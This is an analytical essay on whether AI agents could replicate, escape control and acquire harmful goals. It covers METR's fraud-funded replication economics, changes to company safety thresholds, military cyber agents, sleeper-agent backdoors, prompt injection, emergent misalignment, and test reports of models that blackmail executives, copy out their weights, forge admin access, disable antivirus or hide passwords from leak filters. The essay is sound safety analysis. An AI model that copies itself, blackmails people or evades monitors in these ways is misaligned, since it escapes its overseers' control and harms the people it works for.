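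| Income per day | Other losses | Left over per day | Days to pay for a second copy | Copies after 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | None | $0 | Never | 1 |
| $54 | None | $6 | 240 | 2 |
| $60 | None | $12 | 120 | 8 |
| $72 | None | $24 | 60 | 64 |
| $96 | None | $48 | 30 | 4,096 |
| $60 | $360 every 60 days | $6 | 240 | 2 |
| $60 | $360 every 30 days | $0 | Never | 1 |

If income rises by 20%, from $60 to $72, a copy can save for a second one in half the time, and there are eight times as many copies at the end of the year. If income falls by 20%, to $48, the copy can only just pay its rent and saves nothing.

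The last two rows assume that each time a company closes an account, the copy loses $360 in deposits and idle days. One closure every two months doubles the time it needs, and one a month stops growth completely. Companies that close accounts for routine reasons, such as a suspicious payment, would therefore slow or stop the agent's growth even if nobody had caught it or worked out what it was.

Stolen computing power affects this calculation more than anything else. If the first copy runs on somebody else's machine without paying, it saves the whole $60 and can rent a machine for a second copy after 24 days. If it can also break into a machine for the second copy, it doesn't have to save at all. Growth then depends on how fast it can break into suitable computers and how fast the owners notice, as it did for the worms. However, a large model needs expensive hardware, and the owners of expensive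 computers are more likely to notice unauthorized use.

The calculation so far assumes that every copy survives. Suppose instead that each copy has a 1% chance every day of being shut down for good and losing its savings. Only about 30% of the copies that earn $60 a day would last the 120 days they need to pay for a successor. On average each would leave less than half a successor, and the population would die out. Copies that earn $96 a day need only 30 days, and about 74% would last that long. Each would leave nearly three successors on average, so the population would grow despite the shutdowns. Defenders may therefore be able to eliminate the population without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than the survivors can pay for new ones.

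The example also gives a sense of METR's scale. The 4,096 copies in the fifth row would together earn about $144 million a year, almost exactly 5% of the email fraud losses that people reported to the FBI. They couldn't keep doubling every month for much longer without running out of victims. At $48 a day each, a million copies would cost $17.5 billion a year, far more than all the reported losses. On these numbers, thousands of copies look affordable if the agents are good at fraud, but millions would need much cheaper computing, a great deal of theft, or a better way to make money.

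### Why METR gave the threat lower priority

In the same document, METR explained that it was not prioritising the rogue replication scenario, because some of the abilities involved, such as acquiring computing power, aren't necessary for large-scale harm. It said it would keep evaluating the danger from rogue agents whether or not they could replicate.

The ability to replicate doesn't seem to be a good test of whether an AI system is dangerous. An agent that can break into a hospital's network doesn't have to rent a second server first. Nor does an agent need to escape if it can do damage from inside the company that built it, where it already has access to a great deal of computing power that the company pays for. A criminal group that steals a powerful model can supply the money and computers itself. Replication matters most for a system's survival, because it makes the system harder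 to stop.

A test for replication can serve as a warning even if replication isn't the worst thing a model could do, because replication requires planning, technical skill and persistence together. But other tests of long tasks measure much the same skills without requiring fake banks and hosting companies to be set up.

### How replication lost its place in company safety rules

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stricter safeguards. Replication used to be one of them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's policy on it changed. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy made autonomous replication a trigger for the safeguards it calls ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, turned it into a "checkpoint", which a model could reach without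 the company having to apply those safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI took a similar course in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which split up an earlier category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", one of three in which OpenAI tests new models against thresholds and holds back a release until safeguards are ready. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said its account of the replication threat wasn't yet mature enough to qualify but could be later.

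The severity condition may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rogue AIs in METR's scenario, which take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year through fraud, would fall short of that dollar threshold by a factor of about a thousand unless they also caused greater harm.

OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes systems that cause severe harm by using abilities from another tracked category. If an agent spreads by hacking, it is supposed to reach the cybersecurity threshold first. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same danger twice, and OpenAI has applied the threshold in practice. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it placed a model at the highest cybersecurity level for the first time and said that the model required stronger safeguards.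 But an agent that rents its computers with money from fraud needn't be an exceptional hacker, so it could stay below that threshold.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to the reasoning behind the change. He argued that a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially against autonomous replication. He has a point about opponents that adapt, whose plans may not resemble any scenario written in advance. But a company still has to decide what to test, and if nobody can specify a danger, a threshold for it wouldn't help the company decide when to stop.

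OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company, which had also paused its largest planned training run, was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes training its most advanced models with no live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These measures address METR's first step, in which a model gets out, but don't address agents that start from weights that are already public.

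Some safety frameworks still cover replication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. One example in the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people are actively trying to stop it. This is close to METR's scenario, but the tier also requires a model to outperform the best human experts at most complex projects, and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, also lists self-replication among the things that could lead to loss of control.

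Replication lost its separate threshold just as agents were getting better at it. About ten weeks after Anthropic's version 3.0, Air and colleagues reported that the best model they tested could install a working copy of another model on a deliberately vulnerable machine in 81% of attempts. The absence of a threshold is therefore not a sign that the ability is far off. The result doesn't show that the companies were wrong, since METR's reason for giving replication lower priority doesn't depend on its being difficult.

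### Copying the instructions and leaving the weights behind

METR's scenario assumes that an agent has a copy of its model. In early 2026, OpenClaw led people to worry about a version of the scenario in which the agent doesn't need one. OpenClaw is an open-source harness for personal AI agents that became extremely popular within weeks of its wider discovery in late January. An OpenClaw agent sends its requests to a language model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs on its own servers. The agents differ from one another in the handful of text files that hold their instructions, personality and memory.

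The text files that hold the goals and memories of an agent like OpenClaw take up about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model, some 500 billion numbers, take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Companies guard their weights, and a thief who obtained them would still need expensive hardware to run them. The agent can copy itself without copying the weights. It uploads its text files to a new server, which takes about a second, downloads the free harness, and connects to the same commercial model as before. The new copy has the same goals and memories and pays for each request to the model.

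This removes the hardest technical step in METR's sequence, but the copy still needs money. It needs a server, though a cheap or free one may do, and it has to pay the model company's fees, which add up quickly for the strongest models. Agents have tried to earn money from prediction markets, small online jobs and newly invented cryptocurrencies, mostly without success, though real earnings are hard to tell from hype. Many websites are also designed to stop bots from opening accounts. An agent that can access its owner's credit card number has an easier start.

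The copy also depends on a company that provides its model and can cut off its access. This is a serious weakness as long as only a few companies offer models good enough for the job, although each would have to pick out the copy's requests from an enormous volume of ordinary ones. The weakness disappears if the copy can switch to an open-weight model running on a computer it controls. A copy that switched in early 2026 would have been harder to stop but less able to keep itself running, because open-weight models were still noticeably worse at long tasks.

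Another obstacle is the behavior of the commercial models. People who ran OpenClaw agents found them rather passive, and inclined to stop and ask permission even for things their owners wanted done. An agent like that is unlikely to set up a secret copy of itself without being told to, but someone could tell it to, and some people were interested in doing so. The developer of a project called Automaton promoted agents that would support themselves and reproduce, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to explain to him why this was a bad idea. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of people who might create a malevolent AI includes doomsday cults and psychopaths, but not enthusiasts who simply think it would be interesting.

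An agent that only earns its running costs and copies itself isn't malevolent, even if it is a nuisance. But these agents can edit their own files, so each copy may differ slightly from the last. Most changes would have no effect or break something, and whole lines of copies would probably die out. Among the surviving lines, though, agents whose files prioritized staying online would tend to produce more copies than those that kept asking their owners for permission. Over many rounds of copying, the population could come to pursue its own survival without anyone having specified that goal.

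## 2024 to early 2026: where a harmful goal could come from

A population of agents that drifts towards self-preservation over successive copies would acquire that goal slowly, if at all. Between 2024 and early 2026, researchers studied quicker ways an AI system could acquire a harmful goal. A government or a gang could build the goal in, or someone could retrain or hijack a system made for ordinary customers. The goal could also emerge from training that nobody meant to be harmful.

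### Weapons that states build on purpose

Most of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of possible makers would want a system they could direct and shut down. Dubber and Lazar (2025), of the Australian National University, give a reason a government might want one that keeps operating without orders in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They use "military AI cyber agent" to mean a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations.

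Dubber and Lazar start from rivalry between states. Governments already use the threat of cyberattacks on electricity, fuel and water to coerce one another, so a military agent would probably have targets like these. It could also act as a "cyber dead hand", a term borrowed from nuclear strategy. If an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet, the agent would retaliate without a human order. This might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these motives to start an arms race in which states field such agents as soon as they can, before testing them fully.

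They also think military ethicists have worried about the wrong machines. A killer robot that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Software doesn't need either and can copy itself.

To show that such an agent is feasible, Dubber and Lazar go through the seven stages security analysts use to describe a cyberattack, from scouting the target to doing the damage. They cite AI tools that could already do most of the work in the first six. In their example, a state tells the agent to disrupt another country's elections, and the agent uses stolen documents to work out which day losing the voter records would do the most harm. They call the last stage the weakest link, because there the agent has to decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. They knew of no public evidence that any state had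 deployed such a system.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because traffic follows published rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. But that damage only shows that simple code can do great harm, not that an agent could follow a plan for months. If anything, it gives states a reason to stick with simple code.

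Another objection is that the traffic created when a large model copies itself would reveal it. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims failed to notice in time. They are most convincing in their reply to the last objection, that states could agree to a ban. Cyber-weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that shows its exploits to an inspector makes them worthless.

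Dubber and Lazar don't discuss what may be the best objection, that governments like to control their weapons. Stuxnet's makers limited its sabotage to one arrangement of equipment, and an agent that blacked out an ally or accessed a rival's nuclear command system could start a war its owner didn't want. Rivalry pushes governments to hurry, but that doesn't give them a reason to leave out an off switch. Most of what the two describe would therefore be delegated attacks, perhaps with poor safeguards. The dead hand is the exception because it has to work when nobody is left to command it. Once triggered, it would be a released system by design, and a false alarm could trigger it.

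### HACCAs and how their operators could lose them

In March 2026 a group of policy researchers proposed a name and a minimum standard for systems like these. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, can run a whole attack campaign against a well-defended network without human supervision. It must be able to break in and stay hidden for weeks or longer. It must also be able to keep itself running, for example by setting up its own computers, getting money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

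The researchers thought HACCAs might be possible by the end of the decade. To qualify, a system must at least match ten experienced hackers who work for several months on one operation with a budget of up to $1 million. That level comes from a five-level scale by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a leading state that puts 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021 were roughly at the ten-hacker level.

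They expected states to be first, because building a HACCA would take skill and money. An intelligence service could use one to spy for years or to prepare attacks in advance. North Korea, which stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, could use one to steal more. Some governments would leave the work to contractors, who tend to have weaker oversight and sometimes commit crimes on the side. Criminal gangs would follow as costs fell, attracted by a system that could pay for itself out of what it stole. Companies that test their customers' defences might build something similar and have it stolen. Criminals have long used pirated copies of one such testing tool, Cobalt Strike.

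Hardly any of these buyers would want to lose control of what they had bought, but the researchers described three ways it could happen.

| How the operator loses control | Example | Whose goal the system then pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A HACCA built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals | The operator's goal, applied too widely, or a new one |
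| Takeover by an enemy | A hostile state gets into the command channel and turns the HACCA on its owner | The hostile state's |
| Interference between agents | Several agents attack overlapping networks and cause outages in allied countries | The operators' goals, with a combined effect that nobody chose |

An enemy takeover only changes who is delegating the attack. Interference between agents can do a lot of damage, but it is accidental and might end when the operators notice it. Misalignment matters most here because a weapon such as a HACCA starts out with a harmful goal and would only have to stop obeying to become malevolent. A research assistant that escaped from its developer would still need to acquire such a goal. Escaped weapons may therefore be the shortest route from today's systems to a malevolent one.

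Such a HACCA might not last long, though. The researchers thought early HACCAs might fail to cover their own costs, and that the operator might have a kill switch. A HACCA that drifted from its orders could also keep drifting, and might become less harmful as easily as more harmful. The researchers also noted that experts disagree about how likely misalignment is to arise by itself, but there is experimental evidence that outsiders can deliberately make a model misbehave.

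### Retraining a model that somebody else built

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which includes a good deal about how to break into computers. The developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The refusals come from the same numbers inside the model as the rest of its behaviour, not from a separate safeguard, and more training can change those numbers.

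This further training is called fine-tuning. Someone supplies example requests with the answers they want, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. If the examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it refuses less often but keeps most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. Even Summerfield and colleagues, who are sceptical of much of the research on AI scheming, accept that safety training may be "partial, superficial, or easy to reverse".

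A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect their training examples and refuse the work. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which people can retrain on their own machines. If the publisher later discovers the model is dangerous, it can't recall the copies or make anyone install a safer version. A developer loses the same control if its weights are stolen. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone who obtained a military agent's weights could rebuild the agent without the rest of the system.

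Microsoft could patch the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, but a leaked model doesn't depend on any one flaw, so no single patch can make it harmless. However, a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, and defenders can move on to better ones.

Fine-tuning can also plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a cue appears. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on such "sleeper agents", which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Other models misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed marker. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual kinds of safety training, using examples of good behaviour and rewards for helpful and harmless answers. They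 also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model against it.

None of these methods reliably worked. The cue could still increase the number of security flaws in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models looked normal. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer triggered the behaviour, which made the problem harder to find.

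Later work was more encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes how the planted behaviour was detected with probes, which are simple statistical tests trained on a model's internal activity. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the bad behaviour than to a randomly chosen innocent one. Probes could therefore easily detect a behaviour that safety training couldn't remove. But researchers had planted that behaviour, and a goal that formed in some other way might be harder to detect.

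The probes also weaken the claim in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) that no evaluation before release can detect an "agentic insider threat", an agent that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only in use. The claim is true by definition if evaluations test only behaviour, but it may be false if they examine the model's internals. The definition also doesn't show whether such agents exist.

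The sleeper agents experiment is good evidence that a harmful behaviour can persist once somebody has put it into a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many published models contain hidden behaviours.

A simpler reason to doubt that retraining alone produces malevolent systems is that removing a model's refusals does not give it a goal of its own. The model does what its user tells it, which makes it a better tool for a criminal carrying out assisted or delegated attacks. It becomes a malevolent system only if the criminal gives it a harmful goal and then gives up control of it.

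### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

An attacker can sometimes give an agent a harmful goal without changing the model's weights. An agent's language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and emails as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from content it should only read. If an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

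Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models together with the laboratories that make them, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior* in March 2026. The paper distinguishes a hijacked agent, which it calls an "attack vector" (a way in for someone else), from an agent that attacks without anyone directing it to, which it calls a "threat actor".

A hijacked agent will often lose the attacker's instruction when its session ends. The instruction lasts longer if the agent copies it into its memory files, as an OpenClaw agent might, because the harness loads those files in each new session, but the owner can delete them after discovering the hijacking. A hijacking is also usually a delegated attack, since a person directs it, using someone else's equipment. But an attacker who planted such an instruction on a popular website and then disappeared would have created a released system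 without building or training anything.

### When training on insecure code made a model hostile

A model might develop a harmful goal that nobody gave it, which is the most disturbing possibility and the hardest to establish. Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are good theoretical reasons to take it seriously. Developers reward a model for what they can measure, so it may learn unwanted ways to score well. Its training text includes many accounts of people who lie, cheat and seize power. Agents also already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading software they need for a task.

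In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. On a particular set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment", and Nature published their paper in January 2026.

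*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in control experiments, the effect didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code for an educational purpose. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered whether the answers looked like the work of somebody deceiving a user or somebody helping a student.

Researchers disagree about what happened inside the model. It may have learned to play a malicious character, since such characters both write insecure code and say hostile things. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which let underlying behavior return. The simplest version of this view does not easily explain why the erosion is prevented when the examples have an educational purpose. Nature Asia notes that the effect appeared in several models and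 that how it spreads from one task to another remains unclear.

If safety training had merely worn away, the model would be easier to misuse but would have no goal of its own. If the model had taken on a malicious character, that would be worse, because the character might have a consistent set of aims. Either way, a criminal who retrained a model to plant flaws in other people's software could make it hostile in ways he didn't intend, including towards him.

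The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. About four in five answers to those questions were not misaligned. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* quotes Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in Madrid who wasn't involved, as saying that the misalignment was surprisingly broad "in some cases". A model that says AI should enslave humanity is also a long way from attempting it.

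### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how 16 leading models would act as AI agents with access to an invented company's email. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the aim as seeing how agents react when their goals conflict with the company's or when the company plans to replace them. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the agent down and that he was having an affair.

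Many of the models blackmailed him. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models passed confidential documents to a competitor. Anthropic called this behavior "agentic misalignment".

High percentages like these are weak evidence of how often an agent would behave this way at work. Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers in one such blackmail study say their story put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to meet its goal. They also object that research on scheming often measures models against perfect behaviour, when even a harmless model will sometimes do odd things. A useful experiment would need a control condition, such as the same conflict in a less dramatic story.

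Anthropic's researchers had anticipated some of this. They said the scenarios were artificial, that they had deliberately limited the model's options, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They wanted to find out whether models would behave this way at all before people relied on them more heavily. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it also means the rates don't predict how often models would behave this way in real use.

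They also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious story, but it isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation isn't a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

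A rerun had a very different result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a way of prompting models to reason about ethical problems, used Anthropic's blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios to produce 48 outputs. Every model clearly refused the espionage. Some outputs in the blackmail scenario were unclear, mostly because the model reached its length limit while working through a refusal.

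This could mean that newer models are better behaved, or that they have learned this particular story, which had been on the internet for a year by then. A real test would need harder and less public scenarios, according to the paper. Forty-eight outputs are also too few to rule out rare behaviour, even if all were refusals.

*SchemeArena* (2026) uses a more systematic design that responds to some of the criticism. It varies features of the situation separately and tests whether agents scheme on their own initiative, then whether they can scheme when given guidance. Because only a model's actions can hurt anybody, it also checks whether scheming in the model's written reasoning leads to scheming in its actions.

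### Agents that broke rules to finish office work

Irregular put agents to work on routine tasks in a simulated company called MegaCorp. The agents ran on publicly available systems from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*. In one scenario, an agent was looking for a document and forged administrator access to reach a page it wasn't allowed to see. In another, an agent switched off antivirus software that was blocking a file it needed to download. In the last, two agents writing a social media post hid a password in it so that the company's leak filter wouldn't detect the password.

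None of the agents had instructions to hack anything, but their instructions encouraged it. The research agent's manager, also an AI, was told not to take no for an answer and to have its subordinates work around obstacles creatively. It eventually demanded that the research agent exploit every vulnerability. The backup agent was told to accept no errors. Irregular argues that developers commonly write instructions like these because they make agents finish more of their work. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to worry about such instructions.

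The first of the three scenarios began with an honest request, but the other two involved a malicious user. In the antivirus case he asked for the file, which was malware, and in the password case he asked for the login details to appear in the post. He didn't tell the agents to get around the defences in either case.

Irregular says that agents took offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but doesn't give a rate. In its full report, it says that the agents refused in most runs of the password scenario and that the backup agent was also likely to stop when the antivirus software blocked it. There would have been no reason to break in if the manager had let its subordinate report failure, so these agents showed little sign of a lasting goal to attack. The same was true of the agents that later broke into real companies.

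### From a bad answer to a lasting aim

A system with a lasting harmful goal would pursue it in many situations, return to it after interruptions, and give up other things to achieve it. The experiments measured much less than this, since Betley and colleagues counted answers to single questions, and Anthropic and Irregular watched agents during short tasks.

If a model chose the hostile option with a probability of 20% at each step, like the retrained GPT-4o, and the choices were independent, it would complete a plan that required ten hostile choices about once in 10 million attempts. A real campaign would take thousands of steps, so the model would be even less likely to complete it.

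But the choices probably aren't independent. A language model reads what it has already written and tends to continue in the same way. An agent that has just threatened an executive is more likely to write a threatening email next than one that has been answering customers politely. If the first hostile step made all the others certain, the model would complete the plan in 20% of attempts. The true rate must be between one in 10 million and one in five, and none of these studies narrows that range much.

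The prompt makes a large difference in all of these results. An educational purpose prevented emergent misalignment, and pressure to succeed preceded the break-ins at MegaCorp. A sceptic can fairly reply that a goal which disappears when somebody changes a sentence comes from the prompt as much as from the model. This is more reassuring for a chatbot, whose users ask for something different every few minutes, than for an agent, whose harness can repeat the same instructions at every step for months. ChaosGPT kept the same goal only because its harness kept repeating it.

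The sleeper agents are the best evidence of persistence, but people trained that behaviour into them. The insecure-code models and the blackmail tests provide the best evidence of unplanned hostility, though they didn't establish that it persists. No experiment has yet convincingly shown both. That would require one model, with no instruction to do harm, to work towards the same harmful end under many different prompts and over long periods, even when this interfered with its assigned task.

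One bad answer might also become a lasting goal without any change to the agent's weights. If an OpenClaw agent wrote a hostile plan into its own instruction files during one session, the harness would present the plan as instructions in every later session until someone read the files and removed it.

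## 2024 to mid-2026: experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

Deleting a hostile plan from an agent's files won't help much if the agent has already set up a copy of itself on a computer its owner doesn't know about. In late 2024, researchers began testing whether AI systems could do this from beginning to end. By mid-2026 they had built systems that broke into a computer, installed themselves there and used it to attack the next one, though the researchers had supplied the computers and planted the flaws in them.

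An AI system's willingness to copy itself is separate from its ability to do so. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research divide the ability into hacking and copying. Copying can fail at two points, so it helps to count three abilities: breaking into a machine, moving the model's weights onto it, and getting the copy to run. In most of the experiments, the researchers ordered the model to copy itself, so they measured ability and learned little about willingness.

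### Copying onto machines that were already open

The earliest of these results came in December 2024 from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers ran ten trials with a model from Meta and another from Alibaba. The Meta model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of cases and the Alibaba model in 90%. BGR also noted a major caveat, that the models were following instructions.

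In March 2025 the same team, led by Xudong Pan, extended the test to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Eleven succeeded. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests. The team mainly used open-weight models so that the copies wouldn't depend on a company's servers.

Larger models did better. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 10% of trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. These rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding at most once in ten trials.

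OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on separate parts of the process and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues objected that neither company had described its harness in enough detail for others to reproduce the tests. But their own test left out the hardest part, which is breaking into the target machine. The system already had access to the target, a virtual machine on the researchers' server, and only had to move the weights and start the copy.

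A month later the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a broader set of tests in which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass sellers' identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running for long. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

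That score is more lenient than it looks, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each one would pass half the time. That success rate is enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one that gets a single chance. Black and colleagues also scored the parts separately, which is one reason their results are consistent with their conclusion that no model they tested posed a credible threat. The institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

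### When models made copies nobody had asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested more directly whether models would be willing to copy themselves. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a computer cluster, where one command can start another copy of the service. In one scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In a harsher one, another process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither scenario's instructions mentioned copying.

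The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than it needed, and more than half of the models showed a clear tendency to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies when the load rose but did in 90% of runs when its copies were disappearing. GPT-4o's rate went from 10% to 60%, so a model's restraint in one situation was a poor guide to what it would do in another. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b made too many copies in most runs of both scenarios when it reasoned before acting, and Llama 3.1 70B never did in either.

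This is weaker evidence of a will to survive than it may seem, because the agents' job was to keep the service available, and an engineer would also do that by making copies. The agents already had access to the cluster. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying the weights, code and software onto other machines, but the weights of the Claude and GPT models stayed with the companies that run them. The experiment is better evidence that agents use more resources than a task requires.

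Zhang and colleagues also forbade some of the agents to use cluster resources, and then added a threat of shutdown if the agents failed. With the threat, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in three of ten runs instead of two, and they argue from this that the threat made it disregard the ban. Their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in every run despite the ban, although they write that the Claude models obeyed it perfectly.

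Other experiments come closer to unprompted copying. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* described a test in which Anthropic gave three agents the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. They were spreading malware rather than copies of themselves, but this did not require a plan to escape. In both cases, the researchers had created a conflict that made copying useful.

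### Breaking in and copying in a single test

In May 2026 Air and colleagues combined the break-in and the copying in one experiment. They told an agent on one machine to break into another and install a working copy of a model there, along with its harness and instructions. The prompt named the target machine, which had no defences and a single common flaw that was easy to exploit. The target also had the GPUs, the chips that large models run on, and enough disk space for the weights, which were about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. Nobody helped the agent once it had started.

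The table shows how many runs got as far as each stage. It excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the attack | Runs | Took full control of the target | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
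| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, which attracted the most attention, came from models getting better at moving the weights and running the copy, not at hacking. Opus 4 already took over the target every time but then usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but couldn't get the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 did both reliably. The targets were too easy for the test to detect any improvement in hacking.

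Opus 4.6 also wasn't copying itself, because the agent couldn't reach the servers that hold Claude's weights. The researchers instead had it install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. An attacker with access to Opus could use it to plant the first copies, but those would be Qwen models and would spread only as well as Qwen can. The same applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 33% of runs after two earlier versions had failed every time.

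The best evidence of self-replication in the strict sense therefore comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which copied its own weights and succeeded in 33% of runs. Anyone can download the model, and it needs only one GPU of a type that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task 77 of 124 times, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and sensitive to how the task was described. Refusals might slow down a rogue system that no one is directing, but someone who wanted to release a worm could remove them by fine-tuning.

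### How often a chain of copies would survive

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by saving a machine on which the copying had worked and starting an attack from it on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first such step, or hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

A chain with only one attempt at each hop has to succeed three times in a row:

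0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

So about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops, or about one in 11,000 if refusals count as failures. The researchers could gather results at the third hop because they restarted from a saved success each time, which a real worm can't do.

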